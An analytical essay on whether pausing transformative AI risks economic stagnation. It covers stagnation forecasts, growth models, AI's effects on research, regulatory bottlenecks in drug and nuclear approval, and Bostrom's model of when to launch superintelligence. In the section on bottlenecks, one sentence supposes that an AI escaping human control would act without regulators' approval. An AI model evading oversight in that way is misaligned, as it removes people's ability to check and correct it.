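Few people have estimated the probability of stagnation. The philosopher William MacAskill did so in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. Its *End Notes* give his probabilities for four courses the world might take by 2100: 35% for slower growth that tends towards stagnation, 30% for growth faster than today's, 25% for growth at about the current rate, and 10% for a catastrophe that kills billions. The book argued that people need to sustain technological progress. MacAskill wrote that he didn't know whether speeding up AI would be good or bad, partly because it might lower the risk of stagnation.

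The forecaster Eli Lifland (2022), in *My take on What We Owe the Future*, thought 35% was far too high and put the figure at 5%. Five members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group he belonged to, gave estimates ranging from 1% to 10%, which also combined to 5%.

Much of this sevenfold gap comes from disagreement about how likely transformative AI is, not about whether growth would fade without it. Lifland gave an 80% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2100, leaving at most a 20% chance of a century without it. He inferred from MacAskill's other numbers that MacAskill put the chance of transformative AI at only about 33%.

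| | MacAskill | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2100 | About 33% | 80% |
| Stagnation if it does not arrive | About 52% | 25% |
| Stagnation overall | 35% | 5% |

MacAskill's estimate would drop from 35% to about 10% if he adopted Lifland's AI timelines and kept his other views. It would drop to about 17% if he kept his own timelines but adopted Lifland's view of a world without AI. Timelines therefore explain somewhat more than half of the gap between their estimates, though Lifland says about half.

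The argument for haste concerns a world without transformative AI, so the relevant figures are 52% and 25%. The 5% figure is not a reason to dismiss the danger of a permanent ban, because it is low mainly on the assumption that transformative AI arrives. Even the 25% is an imperfect guide to the effects of a ban, because Lifland was thinking of worlds in which transformative AI fails to appear for any reason, perhaps because it is too hard to build. A world that bans it would still have today's AI models to help with research, but might also ban other things.

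The rest of the disagreement is about how fast research productivity has declined. MacAskill argued that research effort has grown at least 500-fold since 1800 while productivity growth has stayed level or dropped a little. Lifland accepted the estimate of research effort but doubted the claim about productivity growth. He argued that many of the most talented people now write software, whose value barely shows up in the statistics, so true productivity growth might be 5 to 50 times what it was in 1800. The top of that range is hard to believe. If productivity grew by half a percent a year in 1800, a 50-fold increase would mean growth of 25% a year today, and people would notice if their lives improved that quickly. A fivefold increase is conceivable, but it would still leave research productivity down 100-fold.

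Lifland also objected that returns diminish within a scientific paradigm but recover when a new one begins. For example, after GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers quickly found easy ways to improve language models. This is a fair objection to arguments based on a single field, such as MacAskill's comparison of Einstein, who worked alone, with the thousands of physicists at the Large Hadron Collider. It is weaker against figures for the whole economy, which already include the gains from the transistor, molecular biology and the internet. A bigger paradigm could still change the trend, but nobody can predict when one will come. Lifland's last objection was that countries facing stagnation would turn to other technologies, above all genetic enhancement.

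Both forecasts also differ somewhat from what the first premise describes. MacAskill's 35% includes growth only "somewhat slower" than 2–4% a year, and it refers to total output, not income per person. If population stopped growing and income per person kept rising by 1.5% a year, total growth would fall below 2% even though people were still getting richer at a healthy pace. His probability for a near stop must have been lower than 35%, perhaps much lower.

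By 2025 MacAskill was writing mostly about the risk that progress would be too fast. In March he and Fin Moorhouse published "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" at Forethought, a research organization he had helped start. They argued that AI could soon compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less, and that institutions would struggle to keep up. He had changed his mind about AI timelines, but that doesn't settle what would happen in a world that chose not to build such AI.

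### A slow fade or a near stop

The economists' case supports a slowdown much better than a sudden stop. Suppose growth in income per person falls in a straight line from 2% a year now to 0.3% a century from now. After 30 years, people would be about 70% richer than today, compared with about 80% if growth had stayed at 2%. After a century, they would be about three times as rich as today instead of seven times. The loss is eventually very large, but little of it falls in the first few decades, when a pause in AI development would have its effect. If growth stopped tomorrow, people would be no richer after 30 years, and a technology that could restart growth would be far more urgent.

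Population decline is slower still. The UN projects that the world will have about 2 billion more people in 2100 than now, so the pool of potential researchers will probably be larger. The number of people able to become researchers could peak earlier, since the populations of China, Japan and much of Europe are already shrinking and most of the growth will be in sub-Saharan Africa, where few people can become researchers today. That is a reason to build universities there, but it doesn't suggest that the world is about to lose the ability to develop AI.

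Low birth rates take generations to depopulate a country, so a quicker stop to growth would need a different cause. Thiel's explanation, that fearful institutions block new technology, could in principle provide one, because governments can tighten rules within years. But they can also loosen them as quickly, and neither the growth equation nor the estimates of β show how likely either change is.

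A slowdown in growth over a century or more is therefore a serious objection to giving up AI permanently, but a much weaker reason to want it in 2030 rather than 2045. Supporters of acceleration could answer that a 15-year delay might become permanent, but estimates of research productivity cannot show whether it would.

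## How AI could restart growth

In the growth equation, progress fades because only people do research, and their number can't be increased at will. AI that did research would change this. Once a company had trained such a system, it could run as many copies as its chips allowed, so the number of effective researchers would depend on the supply of chips and electricity instead of births. The economy could spend part of its output on more chips, and the AI researchers' discoveries would raise output further.

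Keeping incomes growing at today's pace would take much less than an explosion. With λ at 1 and β at 3, growth of 2% a year requires research effort to grow by 6% a year. After a century, the world would need more than 300 times as much research effort as now. No human population could supply that, but AI chips might, at least for a while. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold each year. That pace can't last, because spending on chips can't outgrow the economy forever. In the long run, sustaining growth this way depends on whether AI research generates enough income to fund its own expansion.

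### When growth is steady, faster or explosive

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat research as a collection of tasks that machines gradually take over. If AI takes over some of the tasks and then stops, the tasks still done by people soon limit progress. Technology ends up more advanced than it would have been, but its long-run growth rate stays the same. If AI instead takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, the same number of people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, which has the same effect as a growing number of researchers. If β is 0.5, bottlenecks are moderately strong, and AI takes over 0.5% of the remaining tasks each year, a constant number of researchers can sustain growth of 2% a year.

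This works only if the supply of machines keeps up. With a β of 3, the supply falls behind as long as people still make most other goods. Output grows too slowly to pay for the machines needed to solve ever harder problems, so growth fades even though AI does most of the research.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, give a condition for escaping this. Let γ measure how strongly output responds to the number of machines, counting AI workers as machines. If γ is 1, doubling the machines doubles output. Doubling research spending also eventually multiplies technology by 2^(λ/β). What matters is the sum

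γ + λ/β

If the sum is above 1, doubling both machines and research more than doubles output. The economy can then more than fund the next doubling, so each doubling comes sooner than the last. For the US economy, λ/β is about 0.32.

| | γ | Output after doubling machines and research | Growth with a constant population |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does all research, people do most other work | 0.33 | 1.6 times | Fades |
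| Borderline case | 0.68 | 2 times | Steady |
| AI does all work | 1 | 2.5 times | Accelerates |

So an AI that replaced every scientist but nobody else might not be enough to restart growth. In their review of the literature, Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically by itself, while automating research alone might not.

Erdil and Besiroglu also show that cheap AI workers could produce very fast growth without any other new technology. If an AI that does one person's work costs $15,000 in computing, an economy that invests 20% of its output could grow by 30% a year, which is their threshold for "explosive" growth. The $15,000 figure rests on a guess about how much computation the human brain performs. If the brain performs ten times more, the economy would have to invest everything it produced to grow that fast, at least at 2023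 hardware prices. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

The condition doesn't show how quickly any of this would happen. *GATE* (2025), a simulation by the research organization Epoch AI, combines a model of how computing power produces better AI with models of automation and growth. It includes adjustment costs, since spending ten times as much on chip factories doesn't produce ten times as many within a year. Users choose the parameters, so the accuracy of the results depends on their guesses.

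The average β for the whole economy may also be too pessimistic. AI systems that do research run on computer chips, for which β is only about 0.2. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) therefore models several research sectors whose advances help one another, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite output within six years. In practice, this means that growth would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it.

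### Why slow tasks can hold everything back

The opposing argument goes back to the economist William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Farming became so productive that food is now a small part of spending in rich countries, and further gains in farming barely raise total income. Work whose productivity grows slowly, such as nursing, makes up a growing share of the economy and lowers its average growth. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, without any acceleration in economic growth.

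The same thing can happen inside a research project. Suppose a laboratory spends five weeks designing each experiment and five weeks running it. If AI makes the design work instantaneous, each experiment still takes five weeks, so the laboratory is only twice as fast. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022) notes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that, by the same arithmetic, speeding up nine-tenths of the work without limit makes the whole only ten times faster.

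Erdil and Besiroglu answer that people whose work AI takes over can move to the work that remains. If all the designers can help run experiments, and the work divides neatly, the laboratory becomes four times as fast instead of twice as fast. With nine-tenths of the work automated, the gain is 100-fold instead of tenfold. Extra staff may speed up building equipment or collecting samples, but they can't make cells grow faster.

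*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) applies this weak-link reasoning to the whole US economy. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, and in the paper's model, making it infinitely productive raises GDP by about 2% at most. Doing the same for all cognitive work, about a third of GDP, raises GDP by only 18%.

The 18% gain depends heavily on σ, which measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. At 0.5, the gain would be 50%, and at 0.75, GDP would more than triple. The calculation also leaves displaced workers idle, so it understates the gain if they can do other useful work.

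In Jones and Tonetti's full model, automation spreads and speeds up research. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. If the whole economy instead behaves like the computer industry, incomes can become infinite by about 2060, but that version starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate. The historical estimates behind both versions are also shaky, because they come from asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when.

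Even in the slow version, growth rises for decades, which supports the claim that AI would prevent stagnation. But this version assumes that population grows by 1% a year. In its central case, long-run economic growth is 19 times population growth, so economic growth would eventually fall to zero if the population stayed constant. If people must always perform 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work. AI that only continues the historical pattern of automation would therefore postpone stagnation, perhaps by a very long time, without removing its cause.

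In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that some of AI's risks could arrive before most of its benefits. Large gains require AI to automate nearly all the weak links, but a criminal may need to break only one, for instance by hacking the financial system. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) endorses his view that the medium-term effect on growth will be modest.

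Dominic Coey (2025) replies that total growth can stay slow while large parts of the economy change radically and living standards rise a lot. If AI made medicine and software nearly free, people could be far better off even though measured growth stayed low because haircuts and childcare had hardly changed. People who worry about stagnation fear losing improvements in their lives, which GDP growth measures imperfectly.

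### Are ideas hard to find for AI too?

Thorstad's other main objection is that ideas get harder to find because the remaining problems are harder. After adjusting for inflation, drug companies got more than 40 approved drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Replacing chemists with machines would not bring back the easy discoveries. He also warns against extending accelerating curves, as a well-known 1960 model of population growth did when it predicted an infinite number of people by 2026.

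Thorstad, however, is arguing against the claim that AI will improve itself until it is to humans as humans are to mice. Restarting economic growth requires much less, and he grants that declining research productivity may be no great obstacle to modest advances. The growth models already include this decline, which β measures. If AI increases research effort faster than problems get harder, progress continues.

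Two other objections concern the extra research effort. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that a million researchers help only if somebody can divide the work among them and recombine the results, though it still predicts that automated research will produce a technological explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects to models in which enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. A million copies of a mediocre AI researcher might never have a crucial idea, so progress depends on the ability of the best systems as well as the number of copies.

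### What AI did for research in 2026

Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on a field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Mathematics is favorable on all three, since a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it. In December 2026, djbinder's "Quantifying the mathocalypse", an analysis on LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025.

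This is strong evidence that AI can find ideas that people had failed to find for decades. It also weakens Thorstad's claim that the difficulty lies only in the problems. But famous problems are not typical of research. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, expect larger gains in biology, where data are plentiful, than in physics, where surprising observations are rare.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI is speeding up AI research, the case that matters most for an explosion. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet". AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. But in November The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement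 a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

Both statements could be true. If ideas about AI are getting harder to find, a lab needs more and more research effort to keep its pace, and AI may have supplied the extra effort. Progress would then look steady even though it would have slowed without AI. But the October report gave figures, while the November remark was a general judgment by an executive with a product to promote, so the case that DeepMind's progress actually sped up is weak.

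Cunningham and colleagues try to measure how far AI research is from sustaining its own acceleration. In their model, the acceleration sustains itself once each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks, raises research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate about 9% per point so far, because engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and Claude models had gained 16 points since Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025. The fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the true value further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over the period, the effect seems to be growing, and the calculation leaves out models released since the summer.

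Even if AI research did pass the threshold, economic growth might not accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as improving algorithms whose results a computer can check, from the broad ones that most work requires. AI could improve rapidly at the narrow ones while hospitals and building sites changed little.

### Productivity in late 2026

The national statistics show at most a faint effect. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour in US business outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. But single quarters are a poor guide. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives the bureau's estimate for the same quarter a month earlier, which was 3.6%. Productivity was 2.4% higher than a year before.

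| | Growth in US output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |

Total output in the same sector has grown by 2.7% a year since late 2019. The recovery in productivity growth from 1.5% to 2.3% is some evidence against the claim that growth is fading. But it only brings productivity growth back to its postwar average, and it began before companies had much AI to use. Output per hour also rises when companies buy more equipment, even if nobody has a new idea. In manufacturing, output per hour has grown by just 0.3% a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity over the previous three years.

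The contrast with mathematics suggests that AI can already do a lot to speed up the production of ideas where computers can easily check the results. It is still uncertain whether AI can do as much for research that needs physical experiments. There is far less evidence that it speeds up the use of ideas, which depends on clinical trials, permits and companies' willingness to change.

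## Whether AI could get past regulation and slow institutions

If Thiel is right that timid institutions cause stagnation, AI that produces more ideas may change little. In the standard example, from Cowen's *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), AI makes good drug ideas ten times as common, but the number of new drugs still depends on how many the FDA approves.

Drug regulators delay new drugs by taking time to read applications and by demanding evidence that takes much longer to gather. AI can help with the reading, but it is less clear that it can help with the evidence.

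### One drug from discovery to patients

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. In September 2026 the company announced that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval (Insilico Medicine, 2026).

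The company found the target at the end of 2019 and hopes for approval in September 2030, four years after the trial began, according to Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives the length of the early stages. Together, these dates produce the following timeline:

| Step | Months | Can AI shorten it? |
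|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target and designing the drug | 18 | Yes, and it did |
| Safety tests, including the first in people | 12 | Slightly |
| Phase 2a trial and preparation for Phase 3 | 51 | Slightly |
| Enrolling 320 patients | 26 | Perhaps |
| Treating the last patient for a year | 12 | No |
| Analyzing the results and applying for approval | 4 | Yes |
| Official review | 6 | Yes |
| Total | 129 | |

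The early stage usually takes 2.5 to 4 years, according to a July announcement by Insilico Medicine (2026). AI therefore saved 1 to 2.5 years out of about 12 or 13. The company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that after that stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

Even if AI had made the design, the application and the official review instantaneous, the drug would still take more than eight years, mostly to find patients, treat them and wait to see what happens. The trial is in China, so the FDA isn't causing the delay.

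The wait keeps regulators from approving many drugs that look promising in small trials but don't work. In the Phase 2a trial, the 18 patients on the most promising dose gained an average of 98 milliliters of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while the 17 on placebo lost 20. But with so few patients, the uncertainty ranges of the two results overlapped. Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF* notes that several other drugs for this disease have failed in late trials over the past decade.

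### Power lines and housing

Getting permission is often the slowest step in building a power line. Developers proposed SunZia, a 550-mile line from New Mexico to Arizona, in 2006 and began to build it in 2023. In between, the military objected to a route near a missile range, and New Mexico's regulators rejected an application in 2018. AI could have drafted the environmental studies in days. It could also have compared thousands of routes and might have found one early that the military would accept, but it could not have given the developers the right to cross anyone's land.

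Housing is similar. AI may soon be able to draw up plans for an apartment building in an hour, but a town that doesn't want apartments can refuse even a perfect application.

### How AI might loosen the bottlenecks

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* lists five factors that would limit even a "country of geniuses in a datacenter": the speed of the outside world, missing data, the inherent unpredictability of some systems, physical laws, and human constraints such as legislation and habit. He expects these factors to hold AI back a great deal at first, but argues that AI would eventually find ways around most of them, though not around physical laws. He guesses that biology could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

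Amodei's main argument about clinical trials is that they are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Statistical theory supports this, because the number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of its size, so a drug that works twice as well needs a quarter as many. If rentosertib's trial needed 80 patients instead of 320 and enrolled them at the same rate, the results would arrive after about 20 months instead of 39.

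The need to detect side effects limits how small trials can be. If a side effect strikes one patient in a hundred, there is a 45% chance that none of 80 people taking the drug will have it. With 320 people, the chance is 4%. A regulator might reasonably accept the smaller trial for a drug that treats a fatal disease, but not for one that healthy people would take to slow aging.

Better candidates would also fail less often. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. If AI raised that to two in ten, the same number of trials would yield twice as many drugs, although each would take as long as before. It is too early to tell whether AI has this effect. Insilico has nominated 31 candidates for development, and rentosertib is the first to reach Phase 3.

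Simulations might replace some experiments. Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025) describes a plan to combine detailed simulations of reactor designs with AI that automates parts of the official review. Simulation should work better for reactors than for drugs, because engineers understand reactor physics far better than biologists understand the body. Somebody also has to check a simulation against reality before a regulator can trust it, which could take decades for an anti-aging drug.

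Very large benefits could also persuade governments to change the rules. Amodei's example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID, which were approved in nine months and which he suggests should have been approved in two. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within two days of the virus's genome being published, so almost all of the remaining time went on testing and manufacturing. The vaccines are the best evidence that institutions can move quickly, but the pandemic was an unusually favorable case. Governments paid for factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and the virus spread so fast that the trials produced clear results within months. More government money wouldn't let a trial finish that quickly in a disease that progresses slowly.

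Competition between countries may have a similar effect in less urgent cases. *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the US health department launched Operation Trialblazer to speed up drug research as American trials lost ground to China. Companies can also move their work to places with easier rules. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that rentosertib skipped an intermediate stage of testing in China, while Insilico planned a combined Phase 2b and 3 study for the United States. But a foreign trial may not be enough for US approval. In 2022 the FDA refused to approve the cancer drug sintilimab on the basis of a trial conducted only in China.

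### How AI might tighten them

When applications take less work to write, agencies receive more of them. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* reports that a government team used AI to turn a safety analysis into a 208-page license application. Opponents of a project can use the same tools to write objections and lawsuits.

Suppose an agency receives 45 applications a year and can review 50. AI then doubles the number of applications to 90 but makes the reviewers only 50% faster, so they can handle 75. The agency completes many more reviews than before, but its backlog grows by 15 applications a year. After ten years, a new applicant waits two years for a review to begin.

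AI also threatens people who are well placed to resist it. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) summarises a talk in which Cowen named elite professionals among the losers from AI and the global poor among the winners. Doctors and lawyers are protected by professional associations and licensing laws, and they sit on many of the committees that would have to approve changes, while the people with most to gain have almost no say in those decisions.

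A serious accident could also lead to stricter rules. After the drug thalidomide caused birth defects in thousands of children, Congress passed a 1962 law requiring companies to prove that new drugs work. If regulators approved a similarly harmful drug after an AI-assisted review, legislators might demand more human checks.

### Slow adoption without a ban

Institutions can be slow even when no rule holds them back. Cowen mentions employees who hate AI and universities run by committees, and notes that electricity arguably took up to 40 years to spread through the economy. In his version of the weak-link argument, people increasingly limit how fast they and AI can work together, so much of the extra intelligence is wasted.

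The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more detailed case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They argue that new AI methods can be invented quickly, but they expect that developing useful products and getting people to adopt them will take decades. Similarly, factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

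Narayanan and Kapoor also give a reason for caution in dangerous work. A tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in the developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on diagnoses doctors had already made. Hospitals that adopted the tool slowly would have avoided some of the harm.

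The evidence on everyday use in *AI as Normal Technology* is weaker. The essay cites a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That was more than two years ago, and AI has improved a great deal since. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply, objects that some of the essay's comparisons use measures that favor its conclusion, and that a change can be slow and still be unlike any earlier one.

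The economist Eli Dourado doubts that better technology helps much where rules and customs are the problem. *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado* quotes him recalling that he once watched a jerky clip over a dial-up modem and decided online video would never work. He was wrong, but he says he would have been right to predict that online video would never contribute meaningfully to economic growth.

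The long history of growth gives accelerationists more reason for optimism. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about explosive growth, the economist Matt Clancy warns that growth models become less reliable the further they go beyond the conditions they were built to explain. Tamay Besiroglu replies that growth is much faster today than it was before the industrial revolution, so large accelerations have happened in the past. Guilds and royal monopolies restricted trade in much of Europe before the industrial revolution, but they didn't prevent it. However, that revolution took generations, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's timescale better than Amodei's.

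### Agencies that already use AI

The FDA gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025. That month, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA aims for 'rapid or instant' drug reviews*, the agency's leaders said they wanted AI to make a first pass through applications, which can exceed 500,000 pages. Some employees were skeptical, and The FDA Group's *FDA Launches Its AI Tool 'Elsa' Ahead of Schedule* describes complaints that the tool gave inaccurate answers in internal tests.

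Approvals did not become noticeably faster. According to *FDA drug delays rise in Q3* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2025), the FDA missed 11% of its deadlines in the third quarter of 2025, up from an average of 4%. The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* found that reviewers met nearly all their deadlines for the 53 novel drugs approved that year, but this excludes any drugs whose decisions were still overdue.

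Neither result is strong evidence about AI, because thousands of people left the agency in the same year and Elsa may have prevented worse delays. Sidley's *FDA's Elsa at Eleven Months* cites testimony by the health secretary that more than 90% of FDA reviewers were using AI by spring 2026. But *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that in November the agency still had more than 1,000 vacancies and that companies were finding the agency harder to deal with. It had also quietly shelved a program for especially fast reviews, according to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026).

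The FDA's deadlines are another obstacle. Companies pay fees for drug reviews, and in return the agency agrees to target review times, typically ten months for an ordinary application and six for an urgent one. Morgan Lewis' *FDA's AI-Assisted Review* (2025) notes it is unclear how faster AI-assisted work fits with these targets. Unless the targets change, reviewers who finish early may start on another application instead of issuing a decision sooner.

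The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reports clearer improvements. NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies* lists six completed reviews that took 99 months in total, instead of the 122 the commission expected. The largest saving was on the construction permit for a reactor in Wyoming designed by TerraPower, which took 18 months instead of 27. In June 2026 a commission official said that AI was taking months off reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*).

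AI is probably not the main cause of these savings. The commission issued three of the permits in 2023 and 2024, before it used AI much. Roll Call's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission updates processes to meet new demands* (2026) attributes the faster pace to a 2024 law and several executive orders, one of which set deadlines of 12 or 18 months. The schedules that the commission beat were also ones it had set itself.

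AI could still help a lot with nuclear licensing. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) describes an analysis of more than 1,200 documents, which found that exchanges of information dominate dealings between the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and applicants. Language models are good at answering requests for information. But a reactor may not get built even after its design is approved. NuScale spent about seven years and $500 million on licensing its first design. In 2023, months after the commission certified the design, the company and a group of Utah utilities cancelled the first plant because costs had risen and too few towns wanted the power.

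### What bottlenecks do to the cost of delay

If institutions limit what AI can achieve, accelerating AI brings smaller benefits, and delaying it costs less. Cowen estimates that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth. If incomes grow by 2.5% a year with AI and 2% without it, a five-year delay leaves people about 2.4% poorer than they would have been, compared with 29% in the earlier example of AI that doubles incomes every ten years.

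The harm from delaying AI also depends on the type of bottleneck. Suppose a regulator can approve only 50 drugs a year and researchers already supply 50 good ones. AI that doubles the supply might improve the selection, but it adds no approvals until the regulator's capacity grows, so a delay before then does little harm. A fixed waiting time postpones the harm from a delay but doesn't reduce it. If every drug takes nine years to reach patients after its discovery, AI that arrives in 2035 instead of 2030 will deliver its first drugs in 2044 instead of 2039, which is still five years late.

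Rentosertib's timeline consists mostly of waiting. This shows that faster AI would do little for people who already have the disease, but not that a delay in AI would be harmless. These patients would gain more from faster trials, which reformers could work on whether or not AI development slows down.

Human institutions may also hold back AI's benefits more than its dangers. Amodei expects legal and social constraints to slow AI partly because a well-aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people to get its work done. An AI that escaped human control, however, would not wait for regulators' approval before acting.

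## What delay costs people alive today

If superintelligence could stop people from dying of old age, each year without it would mean deaths it could have prevented, no matter how slowly regulators worked. In his 2026 working paper, Bostrom asks how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking to avoid those deaths. He takes the person-affecting view, so he counts only the remaining lifetimes of people alive today.

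Bostrom compares developing AI to heart surgery, while some critics compare it to Russian roulette. He rejects their comparison because someone who refuses to play roulette stays safe, whereas 170,000 people already die every day. He also argues that everyone will die if nobody builds AI, in reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

People who die one at a time leave behind children, friends and institutions, none of which would survive extinction. Bostrom's models leave out this difference because they count only years of life, and much of the criticism of the paper is about that choice.

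### The go/no-go rule

In the simplest model, the world either launches superintelligence now or never does. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that rejuvenation would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If a launch kills everyone at once with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

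(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97%. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

The general rule also allows for changes in the quality of life:

x < 1 − (q0·m1)/(q1·m0)

Here m0 and m1 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q0 and q1 measure how good a year of life is before and after. If life expectancy rises only to 60 years but each year is twice as good, the limit is 67%.

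A reader in the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's paper pointed out that this rule would also justify killing 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the model is meant to show only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that there may be moral reasons to treat deliberate killing differently from letting technology advance. His defense of the arithmetic is reasonable, but it implies that a gain in average life expectancy doesn't settle what anyone should do.

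### How long to wait for safer AI

People can also launch later, after more safety research. Suppose that research removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk each year, and let r be the corresponding continuous rate, which is 0.105 if the risk falls by 10% a year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. It follows from Bostrom's formula that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

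(m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)

If people have an average of 40 years left to live, their annual risk of death (m0) is 2.5%. If the risk from launching AI falls by 10% a year, delay benefits them only while that risk is above 19%. The launch should therefore wait eight months if the risk starts at 20%, and 9.4 years if it starts at 50%.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
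|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favor an early launch. If progress is very slow, people die during the wait and the launch becomes hardly any safer. If it is very fast, the risk soon drops so low that waiting longer would reduce it little further. The longest waits make sense when progress is in between and research reduces the risk steadily over years.

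These waits are probably too short, because in the model everyone is equally likely to die in any year. A constant death rate of 2.5% gives the right average lifetime but implies about 200 million deaths a year, when the actual number is about 62 million. Most deaths happen in old age, so most people can wait a few years at little risk to themselves. At a death rate of 1% a year, which is somewhat above today's, the threshold falls from 19% to 8%, and the recommended wait for an AI with a 20% risk rises from eight months to almost nine years.

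### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds three complications, one after another. The table gives the best wait in each case.

| | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | None |
| Adding a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Also making life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years | None |
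| Also adding risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting means giving less weight to later years. At first it favors a later launch, because most of the 1,400 years lie in the distant future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, they are worth only about 33 years today, and the 40 years people expect without superintelligence are worth 18. The limit in the go/no-go rule then falls from 97% to 44%. Economists often discount money at such rates because people will be richer later. Counting a year of someone's life for less just because it comes later is harder to justify, but many people do seem impatient in this way.

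The more life would improve after launch, the shorter the best wait, because each year of waiting is a year of the worse life. If life became ten times as good instead of twice as good, the 6.7-year wait in the third row would shrink to 4.1 years. Even an infinitely good future would not always justify launching at once, because people would still want the best chance of reaching it. If the improvement is large enough, discounting the future shortens the best wait instead of lengthening it, because impatient people want the better life to start soon.

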